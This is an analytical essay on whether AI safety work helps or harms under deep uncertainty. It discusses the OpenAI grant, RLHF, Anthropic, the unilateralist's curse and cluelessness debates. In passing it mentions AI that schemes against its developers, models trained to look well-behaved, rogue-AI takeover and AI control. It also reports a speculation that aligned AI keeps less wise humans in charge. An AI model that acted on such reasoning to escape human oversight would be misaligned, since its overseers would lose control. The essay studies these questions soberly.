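The philosopher Peter Singer proposed a much more familiar robust action, helping people escape poverty and get an education. He wrote in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that if this is the decisive moment, such help is as likely to push things in the right direction as almost anything else, and if it isn't, "it will have been a good thing to do anyway." Singer was responding to Karnofsky, and feared that a fixation on extinction could make present suffering look trivial and extreme acts look justified.

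The second half of this is hard to dispute, since a child who learns to read benefits whether transformative AI arrives in 2027 or never. The first half needs an argument that Singer doesn't give. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, thought fighting poverty was extremely unlikely to reduce extinction risk as much as direct work such as AI safety research.

Gregory Lewis argues in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* that what is best for one purpose usually isn't best for another. He imagines an opera lover who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts, and then, on meeting someone who cares about human welfare, says that it is best for that too. The opera lover probably makes the second claim more out of love of opera than because of evidence. Poverty relief is one of the best-supported ways of helping people alive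 now, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also one of the best ways of preventing an AI catastrophe.

How much this matters depends on the decision rule. If poverty relief had an invented payoff of 12 in every scenario of the original table, someone who wants the best worst case would choose it over resilience, which can fall to 10. Someone maximising expected value at equal odds would still prefer alignment research, by 28 to 12. Poverty relief would catch up only if they cut the payoff of alignment research in the hard scenario from 60 to 11. A person who doubts that current research will help with future AI might do that, but most proponents wouldn't.

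Singer also recommends that people trying to prevent extinction concentrate on methods that help those alive now and in the near future too, which is a more modest proposal and easier to accept. Improving defences against epidemics and protecting hospitals from cyberattacks would both qualify. Theoretical work on AI systems that don't exist yet would be harder to justify by this standard, even if it turned out to matter more.

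## What should be done about actions that may help or harm?

Alignment research came first on Karnofsky's 2021 list of robustly helpful actions, but four years later he described many ways it could backfire. In the 80,000 Hours interview where he set out his 39 projects, he said that anyone who feels confident of improving the next few billion years is wrong. The problem is sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether an action's overall effect is good or bad. Misjudging the size of a benefit wastes some effort, but taking a harmful action in the belief that it helps is worse than doing nothing.

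### 60/40, or barely better than even?

Wiblin thought people doing some well-defined safety work, on alignment, security or the inner workings of AI models, could be about 60% confident of helping rather than harming, as judged 20 to 50 years later. Over a billion years, 51% seemed more realistic to him. Karnofsky agreed that a narrower goal allows more confidence, but he put the long-run figure even closer to 50%, because people tend to overestimate how reliably they do good.

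If an action has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is 2% of what is at stake. At 60/40, the expected value is 20%, ten times as much for the same stake. But someone who thinks the long-run future matters more than ten times as much as the next fifty years should still prefer a 51/49 bet on the long run to a 60/40 bet on the next fifty years.

These sums assume that the gain and the loss are equally large. At 51/49, a loss only 5% larger than the gain makes the action harmful in expectation, while at 60/40 the loss would have to be more than 50% larger. People whose odds are close to even should therefore worry at least as much about how bad the harm could be as about how likely it is.

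Wiblin also thought most safety work would probably make no difference. If a project has a 90% chance of changing nothing, a 6% chance of helping and a 4% chance of doing harm, it too is worth only 2% of the stake, even though it has a 60% chance of helping if it has any effect.

Karnofsky argued that a method for catching AI systems that scheme against their developers could do harm. Developers might adopt it in place of another method that would have worked, or it might work well enough to convince people that they had solved the problem, so that they moved on too early. Wiblin added that a small group could use reliably obedient AI to seize power. Karnofsky also wondered whether some AI systems might be wiser than people, in which case alignment would keep the less wise party in charge forever. He also said that a researcher might do harm just by annoying the wrong person.

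A research team can address the first two worries, for instance by testing its method on new models and publishing the failures, but it can do almost nothing about the possibility that humans shouldn't be in charge. Worries like this one bring the odds that the work helps in the long run closer to even, and at the extreme they leave us clueless about whether it helps or harms.

Ordinary signs of success are also weak evidence that a project is helping. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, published in 2026, describes "hidden failure", in which a project wins users, citations and funding while doing nothing about the risk or making it worse. Unlike a company that loses customers when its product is bad, a safety group with a harmful idea may keep all its donors. According to the same post, Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 partly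 because of doubts like these.

Wiblin found it hard to believe that safety work as a whole was such a close call. He expected the world to be better off if twice as many people worked on every kind of safety project. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than 51/49, because chance errors tend to cancel out in a larger sample. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, independently of the rest. The chance that they do more good than harm overall is about 58% for 101 projects, 74% for 1,001 and 98% for 10,001. A donor who supports the whole field can therefore be more confident of doing good than any one researcher in it.

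The calculation fails if the projects share a mistake. If they all depend on the belief that humans should control AI, and that belief is wrong, then 10,001 projects are no safer than one. Some projects also work against each other. Having fewer AI developers makes safety rules easier to enforce, but having more makes it harder for one group to take over. Karnofsky thinks nearly anything that touches AI policy pushes towards one or the other, and so has close to a 50% chance of doing harm.

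### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran at the time, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes the main attraction as a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that worked only on the risks.

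Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman reasoned that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else for the board seat, most obviously an endorsement from people known for worrying about AI. Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, advised the funder and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

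Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but said OpenAI had set some important precedents. He also guessed that, without OpenAI, a company less worried about the risks would have been doing similar things. He didn't count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

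OpenAI had other funders, so without the grant it would probably have grown a little more slowly or raised the money elsewhere. This weakens the charge that the grant sped up AI, but it strengthens Hoffman's point about the endorsement. The grant's benefit is just as hard to measure as its harm. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, but outsiders see little evidence when a board member talks colleagues out of a bad idea.

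The board seat also had consequences that nobody could have included in the calculation. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) recounts that Karnofsky left the board after his wife co-founded the rival company Anthropic, and that his former employee Helen Toner replaced him. In 2023 Toner took part in the board's failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anyone judging the 2017 grant today also has to decide whether that attempt helped or harmed.

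### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, a chatbot released in late 2022.

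Christiano (2023) argues in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that researchers have to try simple solutions such as RLHF before they can make progress on harder problems. More ambitious alignment methods use the same ingredients, and a method's failures are easier to study once somebody has built it. Critics reply that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer. They also worry that it teaches models to look well-behaved, which hides problems that developers would otherwise have to fix.

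Christiano roughly guessed that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over his years there and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was much larger. The critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

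As they argued, Christiano and the critic found that their estimates were closer than they had seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, human-level AI would have come one to four weeks later. The critic still thought each extra dollar sped up AI progress three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

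Four weeks is less than 1% of ten years and about 4% of two years. On Christiano's figures, RLHF was worth the lost time if it made the remaining safety work a few percent more productive. It may well have, since many later alignment methods build on it. The small chance of a much fiercer race is harder to dismiss, because an average measured in weeks is a poor measure of that risk.

The commenters also looked for evidence of what AI companies could have achieved without RLHF. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, on answers that human reviewers rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, but OpenAI may have changed the training data too. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which an outsider guessed had been trained without RLHF. Sydney behaved so erratically that the critic considered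 it commercially unviable.

Even a clean comparison would show only how much RLHF improves a chatbot, not how soon someone else would have developed the method. Another commenter argued that if others would have developed it anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner or differently. That seems right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. People who defend their work by saying that someone else would soon have done it should discount its benefits in the same way.

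### Warning people about AI

Landau-Taylor accuses people who warn that AI could destroy humanity of having done more than anyone to speed up its development. He gives three examples. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's research institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, and helped found OpenAI months later. From 2015, AI companies recruited at effective altruism conferences with the support of the movement's leaders.

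Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two of the campaign's leaders why it wouldn't simply inspire people to build the technology. Both accepted that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

This is good evidence that the warnings influenced who founded the leading AI companies, but weaker evidence that powerful AI is arriving much sooner as a result. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from Google researchers doing ordinary work on language. The next big step, training such models on huge amounts of text before teaching them particular tasks, also had nothing to do with alignment. But it happened at OpenAI, one of the companies that Landau-Taylor says the warnings inspired.

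The same warnings also drew in most of the early alignment researchers and their donors. Without them, AI might have come somewhat later, but with hardly anyone prepared for it. Landau-Taylor doesn't weigh one effect against the other, though he thinks the arguments about AI risk are strong enough to justify technical research.

His main concern is that campaigners are now repeating the mistake with governments. He expects officials who become convinced of AI's importance to fund its development, as they have with other powerful technologies, probably through the military. Campaigners can at least plan for this by asking, before they publish a warning, what an ambitious general or investor would do after believing that AI will be immensely powerful and ignoring the rest. If that person would build it, the campaign needs a specific request, such as a safety requirement, that is hard to separate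 from the claim about power.

### Founding a careful AI company

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, citing concerns about alignment. Karnofsky, who has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, told 80,000 Hours that such a company can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. If talented people prefer to work somewhere responsible, rivals have to improve to hire them. And it can tell the world what the most capable models do.

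He also considered what would happen if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He thought progress would slow slightly, but the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to develop more slowly, yet he believes leaving would make things worse overall.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models how this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose two companies each believe that they would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they won the race, and that their rival would have a 20% chance. Each then expects that winning would cut the risk by ten percentage points. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more this cut matters, so the companies that fear it most have the strongest reason to hurry. But they can't both be safer than their rival, and if hurrying raises the true risk to 25% whoever wins, both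 have increased the danger while trying to reduce it.

Whether this describes Anthropic depends on how its rivals respond to it. Karnofsky thinks they would race anyway, so a careful competitor adds little pressure. His critics think each strong new competitor makes everyone else speed up. The evidence on this is thin. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but they may have been about to do so anyway rather than following its example. It is also unclear whether rivals that released models soon after Anthropic did were responding to it.

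People inside such a company are also likely to overestimate its benefits. They can name each safeguard they built, but any harm consists of slightly earlier releases across a whole industry, and nobody can identify which releases came earlier.

### When anyone can act alone

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

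*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this as a possible example of a general problem. If each member of a group can do something without the others' consent, it will happen as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. The most optimistic member therefore decides for everyone, and is likely to be too optimistic.

Suppose ten people, none of them selfish or unusually careless, could each publish a dangerous discovery. Publishing would do harm overall, and each person independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With fifty people, it is over 99%.

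The curse is weaker if people's mistakes aren't independent. If all ten relied on the same report, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would remain 10%. People who worry about AI read many of the same things, so their mistakes are probably partly correlated.

Caution does not always solve this problem, because the opposite error can occur when any one party can block something good. If ten developers must all agree to a beneficial safety pact, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful, the pact has a 65% chance of failing.

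### Consulting others and deferring to them

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position first share their information and reasoning. Doing so may reveal that the one person who wants to act has missed something, or has noticed something everyone else missed. Consultation matters most for newcomers to a small field. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* warns that the more neglected an area is, the more one person affects its course, for better or worse. Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that before making a large grant or entering a new field, his organisation tried to learn everything it reasonably could about the downsides. If the benefits still looked larger, it usually went ahead.

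If people can't talk to each other, they can discount their own enthusiasm. Someone who wants to act should imagine being the only one who wants to, and ask what the others might have seen that they missed. In one example, the action's true value and people's errors in judging it both typically vary by about one unit. If two people can act, each should do so only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 units. If four people can act, the threshold rises to 1 unit.

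If members of the group still disagree, Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to the group, for instance by holding a majority vote or, if that is impossible, imagining how one would go. Members can still believe the group is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief alone. The table shows how much difference deferring makes when ten people judge independently and at least six have to agree.

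| Action | Chance it happens if anyone can act | Chance it happens if six must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and each person has a 10% chance of thinking it good | 65% | about 0.01% |
| Good, and each person has a 90% chance of seeing this | almost 100% | 99.8% |
| Good, but each person has only a 30% chance of seeing this | 97% | 5% |

Deferring almost eliminates the harm in the first row and loses very little in the second. The third row shows the main objection to deferring. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that progress has often depended on people whom the majority would have stopped, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and that people already have plenty of reasons to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour the mavericks. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that scientists now win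 prizes for originality, so there may be less excess conformity left for the curse to offset.

A reasonable compromise is to let people act alone when others can correct their mistakes, and to require agreement when others can't. A researcher with an unpopular theory of alignment should publish it if it gives no one a dangerous capability, since other researchers can ignore it. A company that wants to release a model capable of designing weapons should not rely on its own judgement.

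Deciding who belongs to the group is also hard. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed the risks. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Those scientists could identify one another and meet. A vote among frontier AI companies would be less trustworthy, because most people who thought such companies were a bad idea didn't start one. Bostrom and colleagues describe this bias in general terms, and suggest there may be a case for including people who lack the power to act, or everyone whom the action would affect.

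### Reversible steps and dangerous information

Reversible steps are safer because people can stop if they see harm. A funder can offer one year of funding instead of three, and a company can give a few outside testers access to a model before selling it to everyone. But a funder that stops paying a company can't take back the reputation that the funding gave it, and people may not notice a harmful effect until it has spread.

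Publishing a dangerous finding is the clearest case of an irreversible step, whereas a researcher who keeps it secret can still publish later. This is a strong reason to wait when the arguments are close. After two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and take outside advice. Secrecy has drawbacks too, since defenders may need the same information as attackers. It also conflicts with the advice to consult others, because each person consulted could publish the finding.

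Telling defenders first is one way to reduce this conflict. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a company that can release a new AI model to everyone or give it to defenders early, leaving attackers one generation behind. The benefit of a public release depends on how much more capable the new model is than the old one, not on its absolute capability. The study applies this to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company initially gave only to selected organisations. Early access helps only if defenders use it to fix their systems and none of them leaks the model.

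### Keeping options open for someone else

People who can't tell which of two opposing actions would help often try to keep both options open. Wiblin suggested preparing policies for concentrating control of AI and for spreading it widely, then using whichever suits the greater threat. Karnofsky objected that option value, the benefit of being able to decide later, is "kind of a bad concept" in policy, because the government will make that decision.

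Suppose a new law lets a government shut down AI projects. Using this power to stop a dangerous system would do 100 units of good, and using it to crush political rivals would do 150 units of harm. If the people who drafted the law could decide when to use the power, they would use it well or not at all, so the law would do no harm. But if a future government decides, and has a 60% chance of using the power well and a 40% chance of abusing it, the law's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0, and a slightly higher chance of abuse would make the law harmful in expectation.

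*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* applies similar reasoning to human survival. It disputes the argument that preventing extinction is good even if the future might be terrible. That argument relies on later generations being able to decide whether to spread through space. But if those generations are kind and wise, the future would probably have gone well anyway, and if they are indifferent or malicious, they will choose badly.

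People who write such laws can limit the damage by making a power expire unless legislators renew it, requiring a court to approve each use, or dividing the power between several bodies. But each safeguard would also slow down a good government, which might have only days to stop a dangerous AI system.

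## Does deep uncertainty leave any reason to act at all?

When Wiblin and Karnofsky discussed whether safety work has a 60% or a 51% chance of helping, they assumed that someone could estimate the number. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this when the effects on the whole future count. If these philosophers are right, an altruist who believes that AI makes this century pivotal has no more reason to do one thing about it than another. Karnofsky's advice to prepare would then fail, as would every bolder plan.

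### When unknown effects cancel out

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. Suppose you hold a door for a stranger, who then catches an earlier bus. Tiny changes like this affect which children people conceive, and so who lives in every later generation. Holding the door might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might letting it close, and you know nothing that makes either more likely. In a case of simple cluelessness like this, it seems reasonable to treat the unknown effects as cancelling out and hold the door.

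Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect one action to turn out better than another, specific reasons to expect it to turn out worse, and no clear way to weigh them. The 2017 grant to OpenAI is an example. It may have made a leading company more careful, but it may also have lent that company a reputation it used to move faster. Nobody knows which effect was larger, but that doesn't make them equal. Greaves finds the same problem in charities that distribute malaria nets, because saving lives changes the size of later populations, and it is hard to say whether it makes them larger or smaller, or whether the change is good.

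### Probabilities that are ranges

Philosophers often represent complex cluelessness with imprecise probabilities, a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose a reasonable person could put the chance that a campaign helps anywhere from 45% to 55%, and that the campaign gains V if it helps and loses V if it doesn't. Its expected value then ranges from −0.1V to 0.1V, while abstaining is worth zero. Under a common rule called maximality, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in the set, so neither acting nor abstaining is better here.

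If the chance were exactly 50%, the options would be tied, and a small bonus worth 0.01V would be enough to make the campaign worthwhile. With the range, the same bonus only moves the expected value to between −0.09V and 0.11V, which does not settle whether the campaign is worthwhile.

Raising the stakes doesn't help either, since doubling V doubles the possible loss as well as the possible gain. The proponents' case for acting on slightly favourable odds works only if every reasonable estimate of the chance that acting helps is above 50%, such as a range of 51% to 60%. If some estimates are below 50%, a larger V gives no extra reason to act.

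### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the range is nearly always too wide. The post belongs to a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, addressed to impartial altruists, who give weight to everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live. The argument has four steps:

1. An impartial altruist who prefers one action to another must expect it to have better consequences overall, across all of space and time.
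2. People are unaware of many possible consequences and see the rest only coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over" could mean an AI that is indifferent to suffering or one that is spiteful, and these futures differ enormously in value.
3. Any exact value for such a vague description would be arbitrary. The estimate should therefore be a range that covers every reasonable way of filling in the details.
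4. When the altruist compares two actions, this range almost always includes both gains and losses. They should therefore suspend judgement about which action is better.

Coarse descriptions are harmless in most of life. A gambler can't predict where on the table a die will stop, but cares only about the number on top. An impartial altruist, however, cares about nearly every detail of the future that affects someone's welfare.

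DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, measures to stop an AI from doing damage even if its aims are wrong. The table shows two of the calculations. Both assume that work on control makes a takeover by rogue AI two percentage points less likely, and they differ only in the value assigned to a future run by benevolent humans.

| Who shapes the long-run future | Change in probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
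|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall effect of control work** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

With these probabilities, control work does good only if the benevolent human future is worth more than 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue AI future. The threshold is this high because benevolent humans gain only half of the probability that rogue AI loses.

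The second guess is hard to accept, and most proponents would rule it out, because it makes a future run by kind people less than a third as good as one run by a rogue AI. But another of DiGiovanni's reversals doesn't depend on it. In that one, the benevolent future is worth 0.6 and the rogue AI's 0.1, and control work is good if all the probability it takes from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans. It becomes harmful if four fifths goes to "anything else", which is valued at −0.2 and includes a war that stops people from ever settling space. Someone who is sure that kind humans are better than rogue AI still has to say what would happen if control worked, which is much less obvious.

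DiGiovanni calls the figures wild guesses. They illustrate how a reversal could happen, but a critic can still deny that the guesses are reasonable.

Past mistakes are one reason to take these doubts seriously. Campaigners against factory farming who described how intelligent farm animals are may have increased suffering, if their audience switched to eating larger numbers of smaller animals. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, imagine medieval altruists who had no idea what science would do, and so hoped to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force.

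However, people made some of the best-known mistakes about AI despite being aware of the risk. The campaign leaders whom Landau-Taylor questioned in 2013 already accepted that their warnings might inspire people to build the technology, and may have given this danger too little weight. DiGiovanni can answer that they understood it too vaguely to weigh it properly. But if every misjudgement counts as vague understanding, the track record will support the argument whatever mistakes people make.

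### Why robust actions and preparation don't escape

Karnofsky chose robustly helpful actions because they looked good in every scenario he considered. DiGiovanni objects that people haven't considered all the scenarios, and that the ones they think of aren't a fair sample, because people notice what interests them and what their friends discuss.

*Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, says that the missing scenarios don't cancel out as they do in simple cluelessness. Suppose you support public resilience and then discover that better defences might make governments more willing to race. You should now wonder how many similar drawbacks you have missed, though you might also discover a new benefit tomorrow. Each discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered, and no one knows how to weigh it. Assuming that the rest balances exactly would be as arbitrary as any other assumption.

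Preparation can make things worse, even though it seems safer because it leaves the hard choice to someone who will know more. Saving money can encourage other donors to save too, leaving an urgent project unfunded. Research can draw attention to a plan that turns out worse than what the researcher would otherwise have done. In the earlier example, a campaigner doubled the expected value of a campaign by waiting a year for research that was 80% accurate. DiGiovanni would ask how anyone could know that research into effects on the whole future is 80% accurate, or even better than a coin toss.

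The argument doesn't favour doing nothing, because inaction has unknown effects too. An impartial altruist who accepts it may keep working on AI safety, but can't justify the work by claiming that it makes the world better overall.

### Can the case for reducing AI risk survive a wide range?

Greaves and MacAskill think there can still be reason to act under deep uncertainty. They say no reasonable set of probability estimates includes one on which spending to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

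The expected number of future people is so large that the case for AI work could hold even if estimates of its effectiveness were far too optimistic. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) put that number at 100 trillion or more. If £1 billion cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, it would save a billion lives in expectation, or 10,000 lives for every £10,000. The best charities that help people now save about four lives for the same money. Even if the AI work were a thousand times less effective, it would still save ten lives per £10,000 in expectation.

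This is a good answer to someone who suspects that safety work achieves very little. It doesn't help if the same £1 billion might raise the risk by 0.001%, because the same calculation then gives 10,000 lives lost. Greaves and colleagues illustrate the promise of AI work with two organisations, one of which is OpenAI. Five years later, people who share the same view of AI's danger disagree about whether OpenAI has reduced or increased it. This is a reason to doubt that every reasonable estimate of a particular organisation's effect is positive, though it doesn't refute the claim about AI safety spending in general.

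Greaves and colleagues also argue that some effects are easier to predict because they last. They compare the world to a golf ball blown about a green, which moves chaotically but stays put if it drops into a hole. Extinction is one such lasting state, and a future run by AI with fixed aims may be another. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest replies in theory, but answers that we still need to know which lasting state is better and whether a given action would move the world towards it. The first question seems easier than DiGiovanni allows, at least for extinction and if one expects most future lives to be worth living. The second is the sign uncertainty that troubled Karnofsky, about whether an action helps or harms.

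### Trusting our judgement

People who try to influence how things turn out usually do better than people who don't, even under deep uncertainty. If human judgement about the long-run future is even slightly better than chance, trying to improve that future has positive expected value. Forecasters predict complicated political events better than chance without listing every cause. But they learn from seeing their forecasts fail, and nobody has been able to do that with forecasts about the next million years.

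The philosopher Richard Chappell offers a more direct defence in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026). He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. Someone who gave each of three independent premises an 80% chance would be only 51% confident that all three were true. Chappell also proposes that actions which look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run, and that we should accept this just as we accept that the future will generally resemble the past.

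A commenter replied to Richard Chappell with an imaginary "Anti-Richard", who thinks nuclear war would be good because the survivors might become more peaceful. The commenter asked why we should trust Chappell's judgement over Anti-Richard's. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask the same question about any belief, including the belief that suffering is bad. The commenter objected that we can trust people who say that jumping off a cliff is deadly, because those who thought otherwise died, but nothing similar has tested our judgement about the whole future.

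Chappell seems right about nuclear war, since hardly anyone needs a theory of the next billion years to reject it. His reply is less useful for the choices that proponents face, such as whether to found a careful AI company or campaign for a pause. Well-informed people disagree about that choice, and each side can cite its own judgement and visible benefits.

### Could more research settle it?

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, suggests keeping precise probabilities but recording how fragile they are. You might assign a 50% probability both to a coin landing heads and to a new law improving the long-run future, but a week of study could easily change only the second estimate. Lewis concludes that people should spend more time on fragile estimates that matter a great deal, and less on refining estimates of things that are easy to measure.

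As with the campaigner who waited a year, research is valuable because it lets you drop a plan that turns out to look harmful. If your best estimate that an action helps is 50.5%, acting now is worth 0.01V. If research is equally likely to move that estimate to 56% or 45%, waiting and acting only if it rises is worth 0.06V.

DiGiovanni would ask where the 50.5% came from. Lewis doesn't resolve that difficulty, and he accepts that simply putting numbers on such questions is too glib. But his advice holds even with considerable doubt about the starting figure. If the figure had been 49.5%, and research could move it to 55% or 44%, the research would still be worth 0.05V.

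*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a contribution to the 2026 debate, finds it absurd to doubt even the value of research. Learning is useful in almost every other domain, so it would be strange if people who want to be less clueless had no more reason to study than to do something at random. It does acknowledge that when probabilities are imprecise, new information can widen their range, an effect called dilation.

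Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and you can only say that the chance that alignment is hard is between 10% and 90%. Someone who knows both facts tells you that either the coin landed heads and alignment is hard, or it landed tails and alignment is easy. The chance of heads now equals the chance that alignment is hard, so it has gone from exactly 50% to anywhere between 10% and 90%. You would have the same range if they had told you that it was either heads and easy or tails and hard. Somebody who had to bet on the coin might therefore pay not to be told which of the two pairings is true.

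Few research projects resemble this puzzle, so it is a weak reason to avoid studying. Time is a bigger problem. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) uses simulated agents to test whether acting on best guesses beats refusing to compare. Such a simulation can show that exploring is worthwhile in a world with known rules and enough time to use what one learns. People who expect transformative AI in 2027 may not have that time.

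### The 2026 competition

The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, held from August 17 to 23, 2026, invited people to criticize DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. But the judges were DiGiovanni, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who had all worked on cluelessness before, so their verdict is only modest evidence that the argument is sound.

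Elliott Thornley took first place by showing that imprecise probabilities rule out more options than they seem to. Suppose the chance that alignment is hard could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. One project saves 100 lives if alignment is hard, another saves 100 if it is easy, and a third saves 10 for certain. Neither risky project alone beats the safe one at every probability, since each might save only 5 lives in expectation. But a donor who tosses a coin to choose between the risky projects saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the true probability, compared with 10 from the safe project. Splitting the money between the risky projects would work equally well if each could use half.

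Thornley concludes that clueless people should choose an action that is best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities, such as their own best guess. They would then behave much like people who had never worried about cluelessness. One judge objected in *Results* that this is very weak support. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one estimate but terrible on another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be best. Thornley's rule discourages half-measures but permits either choice, so it can't settle the question that matters most to the person deciding.

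Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to maximality itself. Under that rule, a single probability that favours the other option can eliminate a clear preference. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* proposes a score instead. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected values by the sum of their half-widths. For the campaign with a 45–55% chance of helping, the score against abstaining is 0. At 46–56% it is 0.2, and above 1 the ranges no longer overlap. This seems closer to how people reason, since a case can be weak without being worthless. But the score requires ranges with fairly definite endpoints, and one judge thought these were hopelessly fuzzy in practice.

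### Why not carry on as before?

Some participants thought you could act on your best guess without settling whether DiGiovanni is right. If DiGiovanni is wrong, your best guess is still a good reason to act, and if not, no other action is better, so you lose nothing by following it. *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends a pragmatic view of this kind and favors actions that rest on simple, robust arguments.

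The case for acting on your best guess holds only when nothing else is at stake. A researcher who already enjoys alignment work and harms no one by doing it has little reason to stop. But acting on a best guess could also mean deceiving a regulator or moving away from a sick parent. If DiGiovanni is right, you would then be giving up honesty or care for your parent in exchange for a benefit that you can't show to exist. So even someone who only half believes DiGiovanni's argument should be less willing to break ordinary rules for the sake of the long-run future.

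### What a clueless person can still act on

DiGiovanni limits the conclusion to impartial altruism and similarly far-reaching values. Integrity, compassion and love for particular people give reasons to act that don't depend on adding up consequences for the whole universe. For example, a parent has reason to feed a child without knowing how it will affect the distant future.

Some reasons to be careful with AI do not depend on showing that care will improve the far future. A company has a duty not to expose people to serious danger without their consent, a government has a duty to protect its citizens, and an engineer who promised to report safety problems should report them. These duties may not support a more ambitious project, such as building powerful AI first in the hope of making the future better.

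People can also judge actions by their nearer effects, which is why Wiblin could suggest 60% for well-defined safety work judged over 20 to 50 years. A proposal called bracketing gives this approach a theoretical basis. Under bracketing, people base decisions on the consequences they aren't clueless about. The other joint second-place essay defends a version that starts with the effects on each individual. If an action helps one person, and you can't say whether it helps or harms anyone else, this version favors the action because of the benefit to that person.

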